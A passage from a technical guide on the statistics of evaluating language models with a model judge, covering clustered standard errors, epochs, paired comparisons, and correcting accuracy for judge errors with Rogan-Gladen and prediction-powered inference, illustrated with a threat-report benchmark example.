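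| 2 | 5 | 1.21 | 6.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.41 | 17.64 |
| 0 | 4 | 9.61 | 38.44 |
| | 40 | | 103.60 |

The clustered standard error is √103.6/200, or 0.051. If the answers were independent, the total under the square root would be about 47 instead of 103.6. Only about four reports would have five correct answers, and probably none would have zero.

The total is 2.2 times what independence would give. When all groups are the same size, this factor depends on the number of questions per group, *m*, and the correlation between scores in the same group, *r*:

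growth in variance = 1 + (m − 1) × r

A correlation of 0.3 multiplies the variance of the accuracy score by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √2.2, from 0.034 to 0.051, and the 95% interval widens to 0.52–0.72. The 200 questions give about as much precision as 91 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but it is within the range that Miller's measurements imply. On results from Anthropic's models, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, which has about three questions per reading passage; by 3.05 on DROP, which has about 16; and by 1.88 on MGSM, which has each mathematics question in ten languages. By the formula above, the correlations were roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, respectively. None of these tests is about cybersecurity, so the team should calculate the clustered error from its own grades instead of using one of these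 correlations.

Large groups of related questions can increase the standard error substantially even if the correlation within each group is low. ExCyTIn-Bench has about 74 questions for each of its eight attacks. If results for questions about the same attack had a correlation of 0.05, the benchmark's 589 questions would estimate accuracy about as precisely as 127 independent ones.

Having only eight groups is also a problem because the clustered formula has to estimate the variation between groups from so few. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small sets of grouped questions, Miller's clustered intervals were also too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage at every size they tested. With forty reports the problem should be much smaller, but the true uncertainty may still be a little larger than the formula gives.

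The team also has to decide what counts as a group. If three of its reports describe the same intrusion, their 15 questions belong in one group.

### Getting the clustered error from Inspect

Inspect's `model_graded_qa` reports `stderr()`, which has no grouping by default. The team's log will therefore show 0.034 unless someone changes the setting. To get the clustered error, the team stores a report identifier in each question's metadata and names that field in the task:

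```python
Task(
    dataset=dataset,
    solver=generate(),
    scorer=model_graded_qa(),
    metrics=[
        accuracy(),
        stderr(cluster="report_id"),
        ci_wilson(cluster="report_id"),
    ],
)
```

The list has to include `accuracy()` because metrics set in the task replace the scorer's own.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, when `ci_wilson` is given a grouping field, it first calculates how many independent questions would carry as much information as the data. It then uses a multiplier slightly above 1.96 to allow for the limited number of groups. For the grades in the table above, the interval is about 0.51 to 0.72. Bowyer and colleagues tested only the ordinary Wilson interval, so their results don't show how well this version works.

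### Three sources of random variation

A score can vary randomly between evaluations because the team draws different questions, the evaluated model writes different answers, or the judge grades the same answers differently. The standard error from a single epoch already includes all three sources of variation, because each affects the spread of the grades. Separating them shows which would be worth reducing.

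The judge's share is the easiest to measure. In the earlier example of repeat grading, the judge graded 200 stored answers twice and changed 13 grades, or 6.5%. Half of that rate, 0.0325, estimates the judge's contribution to the variance of one score. (If the judge accepts an answer with probability *a*, two grades differ with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and the variance of one grade is *a*(1 − *a*).)

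Next, the team runs a second epoch, which gives new answers and new grades. Suppose 24 of the 200 questions now have a different grade. Half of 12% is 0.060, which covers the evaluated model and the judge together. Whatever remains of the total variance must come from the questions:

| Source | Calculation | Variance of one score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sampling | 0.065/2 | 0.0325 |
| Evaluated model's sampling | 0.060 − 0.0325 | 0.0275 |
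| Differences between questions | 0.236 − 0.060 | 0.176 |

In this example, about three quarters of the variance comes from differences between questions. That share ranged from about 0 to 0.89 when Indeed compared two ways of prompting five models on mathematics and biology questions.

How much a judge varies also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* ran each judge three times on MTBench, a set of chat questions, and even the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment in all three runs 61.3% of the time. Average scores vary less because changes in opposite directions cancel. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times, and the 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Those intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but neighbouring models in the ranking were often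 no further apart than the width of an interval.

A team could test its judge more thoroughly by copying the design of *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems. It has two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each grade the same 52 submissions four times, and measures how often all four grades agree. It calculates confidence intervals by randomly resampling whole papers 20,000 times, which keeps grades from the same paper together.

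### What more epochs can reduce

Averaging the scores from *K* epochs divides the random variation in answers and grades by *K* but leaves the differences between questions as they were:

variance of accuracy = (question variance + sampling variance/K)/n

The sampling variance here combines the variance from the evaluated model and the judge, and is 0.060 in the example. Four epochs reduce it to 0.015. Without clustering, the standard error then falls from 0.034 to 0.031, and no number of epochs could reduce it below 0.030.

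Clustering makes the benefit even smaller, because repeating the questions doesn't make the reports any less similar or different. The table compares some ways to spend the team's budget, using the same variances and a correlation of 0.3 between scores from the same report:

| Design | Answers to grade | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 reports, 5 questions each | 200 | 0.051 |
| The same questions, four epochs | 800 | 0.049 |
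| 40 reports, 10 questions each | 400 | 0.047 |
| 80 reports, 5 questions each | 400 | 0.036 |
| 200 reports, 1 question each | 200 | 0.034 |

Adding reports reduces the standard error far more than adding epochs or asking more questions about the same reports. Adding epochs takes less work, though, because nobody has to write new criteria, and it helps more when the model's answers vary a lot. In an example from Miller with more sampling variation, two epochs reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. To estimate whether more runs would help, Indeed suggests starting with three or five.

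The team has to average each question's scores across epochs before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent. Pooling all 800 answers as though they were separate questions would give √(0.236/800) = 0.017, about a third of the correct 0.049.

Inspect's default averaging avoids this problem. If a team turns averaging off, ordinary metrics receive every score from every epoch, according to UK AISI. Grouping by report also protects against the problem, because all the answers to a question then belong to the same group.

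Taking the most common grade for each question, instead of the average, changes what the accuracy measures. In an example from Indeed, a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. The majority of three answers is right 78% of the time, so an interval around 78% describes a system that asks the model three times and takes a vote. In Indeed's simulations with three runs, such intervals contained the single-run accuracy only 6.7% of the time.

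Miller also advises against lowering the evaluated model's temperature just to reduce the standard error. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the model's accuracy.

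### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose a second model answers the same 200 questions and the judge marks 130 correct, for an accuracy of 0.65. A simple comparison combines the two standard errors:

√(0.034² + 0.034²) = 0.048

This would be right if each model had answered a different set of questions. With the same questions, some of the luck affects both models equally, because an easy set raises both scores. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which calculates the difference between the models on each question. Suppose the grades match up like this:

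| | Second model: correct | Second model: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First model: correct | 110 | 14 |
| First model: incorrect | 20 | 56 |

The difference is +1 on the 20 questions that only the second model got right, −1 on the 14 that only the first got right, and 0 on the other 166. The average is 6/200, or 0.03. The team then applies the basic formula to the 200 differences:

paired standard error = √(variance of the differences/n) = √(0.170/200) = 0.029

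The 95% interval for the difference is −0.03 to 0.09. The second model may be better, but the data are also consistent with no difference or a small lead for the first model.

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a weaker test than computing a paired interval for the difference. If the second model had scored 0.70, its interval would be 0.64 to 0.76, which overlaps with the first model's 0.55 to 0.69. But if it had correctly answered 25 questions the first model missed, and missed nine the first model got right, the paired interval would be 0.02 to 0.14, which excludes zero.

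These calculations ignore which report each question came from. The team should group the differences by report, using the same clustered formula as before. Pairing removes the effect of reports that are hard for both models, but one model may still be better at long reports or at a particular kind of attack, so differences within a report can still be correlated.

Pairing also makes epochs more useful. Models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions, so much of the question variance cancels in the comparison and sampling variance makes up more of what remains. In an example from Wang, two models score near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. An unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come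 from tests of correctness such as mathematics and programming, and the analysis leaves out clustering, so the gain on threat reports could be smaller.

Wang's rule of thumb for readers who have only one model's accuracy is that the paired standard error of a difference is often close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. In the team's example, the paired standard error is 0.029 and the ordinary one is 0.034.

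To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points, the team would need about 1,500 independent questions with the same variance of differences. In Miller's example, which assumes less variation, the number is 969. An evaluation with 200 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points or more, and clustering would raise that minimum if the differences are correlated within reports.

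### Why more questions don't correct a lenient judge

Every formula above starts from the judge's grades. When grades are 0 or 1, the basic standard error depends only on the share marked correct and the number of questions. A perfect judge and a very lenient one would therefore produce the same standard error if both accepted 124 answers. Grading by coin toss would give an accuracy of about 0.50 with a standard error of 0.035, the same result a perfect judge would give for a model that gets half the questions right.

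The guidance for Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations written for Inspect, also warns that standard error bars reflect only sampling noise and do not show whether a judge's scores differ systematically from the experts'.

Suppose experts would mark 53% of the model's answers correct, and the judge has the error rates from the earlier test against experts. It accepts 95% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones. The raw accuracy will then average:

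0.53 × 0.95 + 0.47 × 0.25 = 0.62

The judge accepts a quarter of the wrong answers whether there are 200 questions or 20,000. The table shows the effect of adding more reports, each with five questions. The last column is the probability that a 95% interval contains the true accuracy of 0.53.

| Questions | Clustered standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance that it contains 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
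| 200 | 0.051 | 0.52 to 0.72 | 57% |
| 800 | 0.025 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 5% |
| 3,200 | 0.013 | 0.60 to 0.65 | Almost 0% |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.61 to 0.63 | Almost 0% |

Adding questions narrows the confidence interval around 0.62, which is the wrong value, so a larger evaluation looks more precise but is more likely to mislead. With 200 questions, the interval often contains the true accuracy only because it is so wide.

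*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that the raw accuracy is generally a biased estimate. Fiedler's claim that it is unbiased only if the judge is perfect is slightly too strong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel. But whether they cancel depends on how many answers are correct, so a judge whose errors cancel for one model will usually be too lenient or too strict for a better or worse one.

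Grading the same answers again makes a score more precise but doesn't remove such systematic errors either, as *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found in essay grading. For 11 judges, the choice between a temperature of 0 and 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated grades. But it moved the judges' average scores by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so each judge was about as harsh or lenient at either temperature.

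Messing includes part of the judge's effect in the error bar by treating the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt as further sources of variation. He estimates this variation by running several judges and prompts on the same items. In his simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because adding items doesn't reduce the variation from judges and prompts.

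He also applied the method to 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges decided whether each response was safe. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as the original setup.

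Like the agreement measures described earlier, this method captures only disagreement between judges, so it misses any errors they share. The interval can account for those errors only if it uses expert grades.

Until it has such an interval, the team can still report its standard error accurately. Miller suggests printing it in parentheses after the score, with the number of questions and groups. The team would report 0.62 (0.051), from 200 questions about 40 reports. A note should explain that the 0.051 covers the choice of reports and questions and random variation in answers and grades, but not any tendency of the judge to be too lenient or too strict.

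## Correcting accuracy for the judge's mistakes

Once a team knows how often its judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, it can estimate the accuracy that expert grading would have produced. In the running example, the corrected estimate is 0.53, compared with the judge's score of 0.62. But the correction widens the error bar, and it can move the score further from the truth if the judge is weak or the expert grades are unsuitable.

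### How judge errors change the accuracy

Let θ be the true accuracy, and let q1 and q0 again be the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A share θ of the answers are right, and the judge accepts q1 of those. The other 1 − θ are wrong, and the judge accepts 1 − q0 of those. On average, the raw accuracy is therefore

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

With the team's measured rates of 0.95 and 0.75, this becomes p = 0.25 + 0.70 × θ. This judge would give a model a score of 0.25 if all its answers were wrong and 0.95 if they were all right.

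| True accuracy | Average raw accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.39 | +0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0.53 | +0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.03 |

The judge raises low accuracies because a weak model gives many wrong answers that it might accept. It lowers high accuracies because a strong model gives few wrong answers and many right ones that it might reject. The bias changes sign where the two kinds of mistake cancel:

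θ = (1 − q0) / [(1 − q0) + (1 − q1)] = 0.25/0.30 = 0.83

At that point, about 83 of 100 answers would be right and 17 wrong, and the judge would reject four of the right ones and accept four of the wrong ones. A strict judge has a much lower crossing point. For the legal judge in *Beyond Case Law*, it is about 0.17, so its scores are too low for any model more accurate than that.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

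Rearranging the equation gives the true accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to judge models:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the team, this is (0.62 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.37/0.70, or 0.53.

The corrected score is below the basic 95% interval around the raw accuracy (0.55 to 0.69) but just inside the interval that accounts for each report having five questions (0.52 to 0.72).

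The formula can produce impossible results. A raw accuracy of 0.20 would give −0.07, because this judge is expected to accept at least a quarter of any set of answers. The usual remedy is to report 0, but the team should also ask why the raw accuracy is so low. The cause may be chance, or the judge's error rates may differ on these answers.

If an evaluation gives partial credit, with the grades correct, partly correct and incorrect, the team has to estimate how often the judge gives each grade to answers that experts put in each category. These estimates form a three-by-three table, and the correction inverts this table instead of dividing by one number. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested this on 1,000 simulated papers with six possible review scores. The simulated judge gave a "weak accept" to about 312 papers when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced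 the count to about 265. Every category needs enough expert-graded examples, so a team with few partly correct answers may have to merge them with another category first.

### The interval around 0.53

The corrected accuracy is uncertain because the team has a limited number of questions and because it estimated q1 and q0 from a limited number of expert grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives this variance:

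variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge graded, *m0* is the number of answers that experts marked incorrect, and *m1* is the number they marked correct. For the team, *n* = 200, *m0* = 40 and *m1* = 60.

| Source of uncertainty | Value in the numerator | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test questions | 0.00118 | 48% |
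| Estimate of specificity | 0.00104 | 43% |
| Estimate of sensitivity | 0.00022 | 9% |

The three values add up to 0.00244. Dividing by 0.70² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.071, about twice the basic standard error of the raw accuracy.

To calculate the 95% interval, the paper adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used for each of the judge's two error rates, and about two of each to the counts used for the raw accuracy. It then shifts the interval's centre slightly. These adjustments make the interval more reliable for small samples. The team's interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.66.

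In the paper's simulations, with 1,000 test answers and 200 expert grades, such intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies tested. Intervals around the raw accuracy almost never contained it, except near the accuracy at which the judge's mistakes cancel out.

The variance formula assumes that the questions are independent. The team can replace the first term with its clustered variance, 0.051², which raises the corrected standard error from 0.071 to 0.089 and widens the interval to about 0.33–0.70.

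A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, can handle the grouping directly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one for a similar problem, where GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity 91/94. The team could copy the procedure in four steps:

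1. Draw 40 reports at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and calculate the raw accuracy on their questions.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and a new specificity at random, as though experts had graded another 60 right and 40 wrong answers.
3. Apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to these three numbers.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### What would narrow the interval

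The judge's specificity contributes almost five times as much uncertainty as its sensitivity. This is because the team's sample has fewer wrong answers than right ones, and a 25% pass rate on wrong answers is harder to measure precisely than a 5% failure rate on right ones. The table shows what the basic standard error would be after different kinds of extra work, if all the rates stayed the same.

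| Change | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.071 |
| Experts grade 100 more right answers | 0.069 |
| The judge grades 400 test answers instead of 200 | 0.061 |
| Experts grade 100 more wrong answers | 0.059 |
| The judge grades an unlimited number of test answers | 0.051 |

About 40% of the answers in the team's sample were wrong, so experts would have to grade about 250 more to find another 100 wrong ones. They could grade fewer if the extra answers came from weaker models, which make more mistakes.

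If the team can influence the mix, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends starting with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong answers. The approximate best ratio is then

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)]

With the paper's small-sample adjustments, the ratio for this judge is about 1.25, or 55 wrong answers and 45 right ones out of 100. This mix would reduce the standard error only from 0.071 to about 0.067, so it helps but doesn't replace a larger sample.

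### Expert grades without the judge

In the last row of the table, the judge's extra grading would have gained nothing. Even with unlimited judge-graded answers, the corrected standard error would be 0.051. If experts instead graded 100 of this model's answers and the team ignored the judge, the standard error would be about 0.050.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when using a judge makes the corrected score more precise than expert grades alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, the judge's J must be at least 0.71 for a model with a true accuracy of 0.5, the most favourable case. The minimum rises to 0.78 at an accuracy of 0.8 and 0.86 at 0.9.

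The paper tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. None reached the required level, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another test of which reply people prefer. These preferences are partly a matter of taste, so a judge with a clear reference answer should have a higher J than these judges did on Chatbot Arena. The team's judge has a J of 0.70, which is about the break-even point.

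This comparison applies only to the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which uses the expert grades only to measure the judge's error rates. If the experts graded this model's answers, their grades also directly measure its accuracy.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge to improve on them. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced the version that most evaluators would use now:

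θ = expert accuracy in the sample + λ × (judge's accuracy on the test − judge's accuracy in the sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the judge scored the test answers higher or lower, on average, than the expert-graded ones. The number λ sets how much weight that difference gets. At λ = 0, the estimate does not use the judge's scores. At λ = 1, it is the original PPI method, which subtracts the judge's average leniency in the expert-graded sample from the judge's average score on the test.

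Suppose experts and the judge both grade 100 more of this model's answers, to new questions of the same kind, and the results match the team's earlier sample. The experts accept 60 and the judge accepts 67. The judge accepted 62% of the 200 test answers, so the difference in brackets is 0.62 − 0.67, or −0.05.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best λ for right-or-wrong grades. It is the test answers' share of all the answers, multiplied by how much more often an answer is right when the judge accepts it than when the judge rejects it:

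λ = 200/300 × (57/67 − 3/33) = 0.51

The estimate is 0.60 + 0.51 × (−0.05) = 0.57. The table compares it with the other methods on the same data, without clustering.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0.62 | 0.034 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.53 | 0.071 |
| Expert grades alone | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.049 |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 0.039 |

The raw accuracy has the smallest standard error of the five estimates, but it is the only one not corrected for the judge's mistakes. Of the other four, PPI++ is the most precise. Its standard error is 20% smaller than that of expert grades alone, and the team would need about 55 more expert grades to match that without the judge.

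*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports gains of a similar size on real data. For two question-answering models, intervals from existing methods with a tuned λ were 83% and 79% as wide as those from human grades alone. The paper's method reduced the widths to 76% and 69%.

The ppi_py package estimates λ from the data unless the user sets it with the `lam` option. The method also works with scores on a scale, such as SecBench's 0 to 10, because it uses only averages.

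### How the two methods compare on precision

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that when each grade is either right or wrong, no standard method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

Their simulations used 2,000 answers, of which experts had graded 1%, 5% or 10%. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, which gives a J of only 0.2, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. With 20 expert grades (1%), the Rogan-Gladen estimate was also noticeably biased.

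They then applied the methods to votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, treating 10% of the votes as known. The average 90% interval was 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. A win rate has to be between 0 and 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals give almost no information about it.

The judges in that test were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and PPI++ doesn't seem to have gained much from them either. Each comparison had only about 41 to 49 known votes. By a rough calculation, those votes alone would give 90% intervals 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than with PPI++. Chen and colleagues didn't include expert grades alone among the methods they compared.

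*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes that result less surprising. The claim that PPI++ never does worse than human grades alone holds only for large samples. In small samples, the paper shows that PPI++ does better only if the judge's grades correlate strongly enough with the experts', partly because the team has to estimate λ from the same few expert grades. The required correlation depends on the number of expert grades.

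*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package, evalstats, that therefore reports PPI results only when there are at least 15 expert grades. The paper also reports about 3.7 million simulated tests above that minimum in which there was no real effect. False alarms stayed at the intended rate, even when the judge was both biased and erratic. But a team that only just meets the software's minimum will still have a very wide interval.

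### Which expert grades each method can use

The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than PPI++, but it can use expert grades of other models' answers. It takes only the judge's error rates from the expert-graded sample, so the share of right answers in that sample doesn't matter. PPI++ uses that share as its initial estimate of accuracy, so the sample has to represent the tested model's answers on the whole test.

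Suppose the expert-graded answers came from a weaker model with a true accuracy of 0.30. The judge has the same error rates as before, so it accepts 46% of them. The evaluated model's raw accuracy is still 0.62 and its true accuracy 0.53. On average, the methods would then give:

| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.53 | 0 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 0.46 | −0.07 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.17 |
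| Expert grades alone | 0.30 | −0.23 |

PPI++ does worse than the original PPI here because it gives more weight to the experts' 0.30, which was measured on the wrong model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports the same pattern of bias in simulations where the true accuracy of the test stayed at 0.5 while that of the expert-graded sample varied from 0.25 to 0.75. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

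Fiedler shows that PPI++ can't avoid this trade-off. It is unbiased with another model's expert grades only if λ = 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen estimate. With the team's numbers, PPI++ then gives 0.60 + (0.62 − 0.67)/0.70 = 0.53, the same as Rogan-Gladen.

To compare four models with PPI++, the team would need expert grades for each one, which would take about 67 hours at 100 answers per model. With Rogan-Gladen, one sample of 100 answers could serve all four models and take a quarter of the time, but only if the judge has the same error rates on every model's answers.

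### One set of error rates for two models

If the team corrects two models with the same q1 and q0, most of the formula cancels when it subtracts one result from the other:

corrected difference = raw difference / J

The judge's errors shrink the difference between the two models' scores, so the correction divides the raw difference by J. With a J of 0.70, the team's raw difference of 0.03 becomes 0.043. Its standard error grows by almost the same factor, from 0.029 to 0.042. Correcting both models with the same error rates therefore can't change which one is ahead, and it adds almost no evidence that the lead is real.

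The stretching does harm when the judge is more lenient towards one model. The raw difference then includes the difference in leniency, and the correction stretches that too. Fiedler derives the resulting error when a team corrects model A with error rates measured on model B:

error = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

In this formula, θ is model A's true accuracy, the differences are A's rates minus B's, and J is the value for model B. Suppose A's true accuracy is 0.53 and the judge's specificity is 10 percentage points lower on A's answers than on B's, perhaps because A writes more fluently. A's corrected accuracy will be too high by 0.47 × 0.10/J. This error is 0.07 if J is 0.70, 0.13 if J is 0.35, and 0.47 if J is 0.10.

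Fiedler simulated comparisons in which one model was truly 5 points better. When the judge's J differed by 0.05 between the models, Rogan-Gladen intervals that used the same rates for both models missed the true difference too often, even with a moderately good judge, and did so more often as J fell. In other simulations, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest gap, the shared correction was more biased than the raw difference, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. With separate expert-graded samples for each model, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time when J varied, and this rate was fairly stable as the gap in J between the models grew.

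### The comparison with the wrong sign

The errors were even larger when Fiedler applied the methods to real MMLU-Pro answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. He treated the answer key as correct, used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates, and tested the methods on the rest. For the shared correction, he measured the error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models, as a team might do if it had no budget to label a new model's answers.

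These are the results on the biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column is Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with its 95% interval.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Raw accuracy | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
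| PPI++, separate samples | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) |

Gemma was about 5 points better than Qwen, but correcting with shared error rates makes it appear 33 points worse, with an interval far from zero. The raw difference of −0.127 already had the wrong sign before the correction. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Dividing the raw difference by Qwen's J of 0.38 then made it 2.6 times as large.

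Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful. The judge's J on Gemma's answers was 0.09, with an interval of −0.06 to 0.25, so its grades may have contained no information about whether those answers were correct. PPI++ got the sign of the lead right but estimated it at three times its true size, and its interval excluded the true value.

A low J also magnifies ordinary discrepancies in a single model's score. Given the judge's error rates on Qwen's own answers, Qwen's true accuracy of 0.718 should have produced a raw accuracy of about 0.88 on the test, but the judge accepted only 0.826 of the answers. The correction divides that gap of 0.054 by J, which is 0.38, so Qwen's corrected score fell 0.14 below its true accuracy.

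The mathematics questions better show what could happen with a passable judge. The two models were almost equally accurate, with a true difference of +0.003. Mistral Large's J was moderate for both models, and the interval for the difference between the two J values included zero, so a team could reasonably have concluded that sharing one correction was safe. The shared correction nevertheless gave an estimated accuracy difference of −0.089, with an interval of −0.156 to −0.030, while PPI++ gave −0.009, with an interval that included the true value.

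In law, Mistral Large's raw scores were 0.723 and 0.698, while the true accuracies were 0.334 and 0.308. The raw difference of 0.025 was close to the true difference of 0.026 because the judge inflated both scores by about 0.39. An accurate difference between two scores therefore does not show that the scores themselves are accurate.

These judges had a harder task than the team's, because Fiedler removed the final answer from each reply and asked them whether the reasoning led to the right option, without showing them the answer key. A judge with a good criterion should have a higher J and smaller differences between models, but the same formulas apply, so a team can't assume that its judge avoids these problems.

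### When to correct the score

A Rogan-Gladen estimate can have a larger average squared error than the uncorrected score, according to a 2003 analysis by Greiner that Fiedler cites. For the team's judge, whether correction helps depends on the true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 0.53, the raw score is about 0.09 too high on average. Combined with its standard error of 0.034, this bias gives a typical error of about 0.10, compared with 0.07 for the corrected score. At a true accuracy of 0.75, the raw score is only 0.025 too high on average, and its typical error is about 0.04, compared with about 0.06 for the corrected score, because the correction adds more random error than the bias it removes.

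The right choice depends mainly on whose answers the experts graded:

- **Use PPI++** if experts have graded a random sample of at least several dozen answers from every model in the report. The team should also calculate the accuracy from expert grades alone. If the PPI++ interval isn't clearly narrower, the expert accuracy is simpler to explain.
- **Use Rogan-Gladen** for a single model's accuracy if most of the expert grades are for other models, J is around 0.7 or higher, and there is good reason to think that the judge treats the models alike. The bootstrap interval should accompany it. The team shouldn't use shared error rates to claim that one model beats another.
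- **Report the raw accuracy with the error rates** if the expert-graded sample is too small or too different from the test to support a correction. The report should include q1, q0 and the counts behind them, and describe the score as the share that the judge accepted. If the raw accuracy is near the point where the bias changes sign, the team can add that the judge's mistakes probably cancel.
- **Discard the judge's grades** if the interval for J includes zero or comes close to it on any model that matters. No formula can recover information that the grades don't contain. The team can publish the expert accuracy, improve the criteria or test another judge.

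The 0.7 figure is a rough guide based on the comparison with expert grades, and Fiedler doesn't set a minimum. He treats J and how much it differs between models as warning signs, because a reassuring result doesn't prove that a correction is safe. When J is low, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result. The team should therefore choose its method before it sees the corrected scores.

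A team that only needs to decide whether a model passes a fixed threshold can also use a corrected pass-or-fail test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds one from the judge's error rates, which it estimates using expert grades. The test limits false passes, even when the sample is small.

If four models contributed equally to the team's expert-graded sample, only 25 of the answers are from the model that scored 0.62. That is too few to use PPI++ or to check reliably whether the judge's error rates are the same for every model. The team can publish 0.53 as its best estimate, with the clustered interval of 0.33 to 0.70, next to the raw 0.62. It also has to state that the correction uses error rates pooled across the four models. If experts graded another 75 of this model's answers, about 13 hours of work for two people, the team could use PPI++ and would no longer have to assume that the error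 rates are the same.

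## Assessing a score that someone else has published

Someone choosing a model from a published evaluation usually has much less information than the team that ran it. Suppose a report gives an accuracy of 0.62, with a standard error of 0.034, on 200 questions about threat reports, and mentions that a language model graded the answers. Even if that judge was fairly good, the true accuracy could be from about 0.5 to 0.8.

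Six questions help a reader decide what conclusions the score supports. They are in this order because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Which model graded the answers? The publisher should name the exact version. If it names no judge, the evaluated model may have graded itself, which is Inspect's default. If two models had different judges, the reader shouldn't compare their scores.
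2. What did the judge grade against? A few complete examples, each with the question, criterion, answer and grade, are more useful than a description of the method. They let a reader with some security knowledge check whether the judge accepted answers as vague as "scheduled tasks".
3. How did missing grades count? Simple arithmetic sometimes reveals this. When every answer is either right or wrong, the accuracy multiplied by the number of questions should be a whole number. For example, 62% of 200 is 124. But 65.96% of 200 is 131.9, so a publisher reporting that figure must have left some answers out of the denominator. The check doesn't work with partial credit, several epochs or a heavily rounded score.
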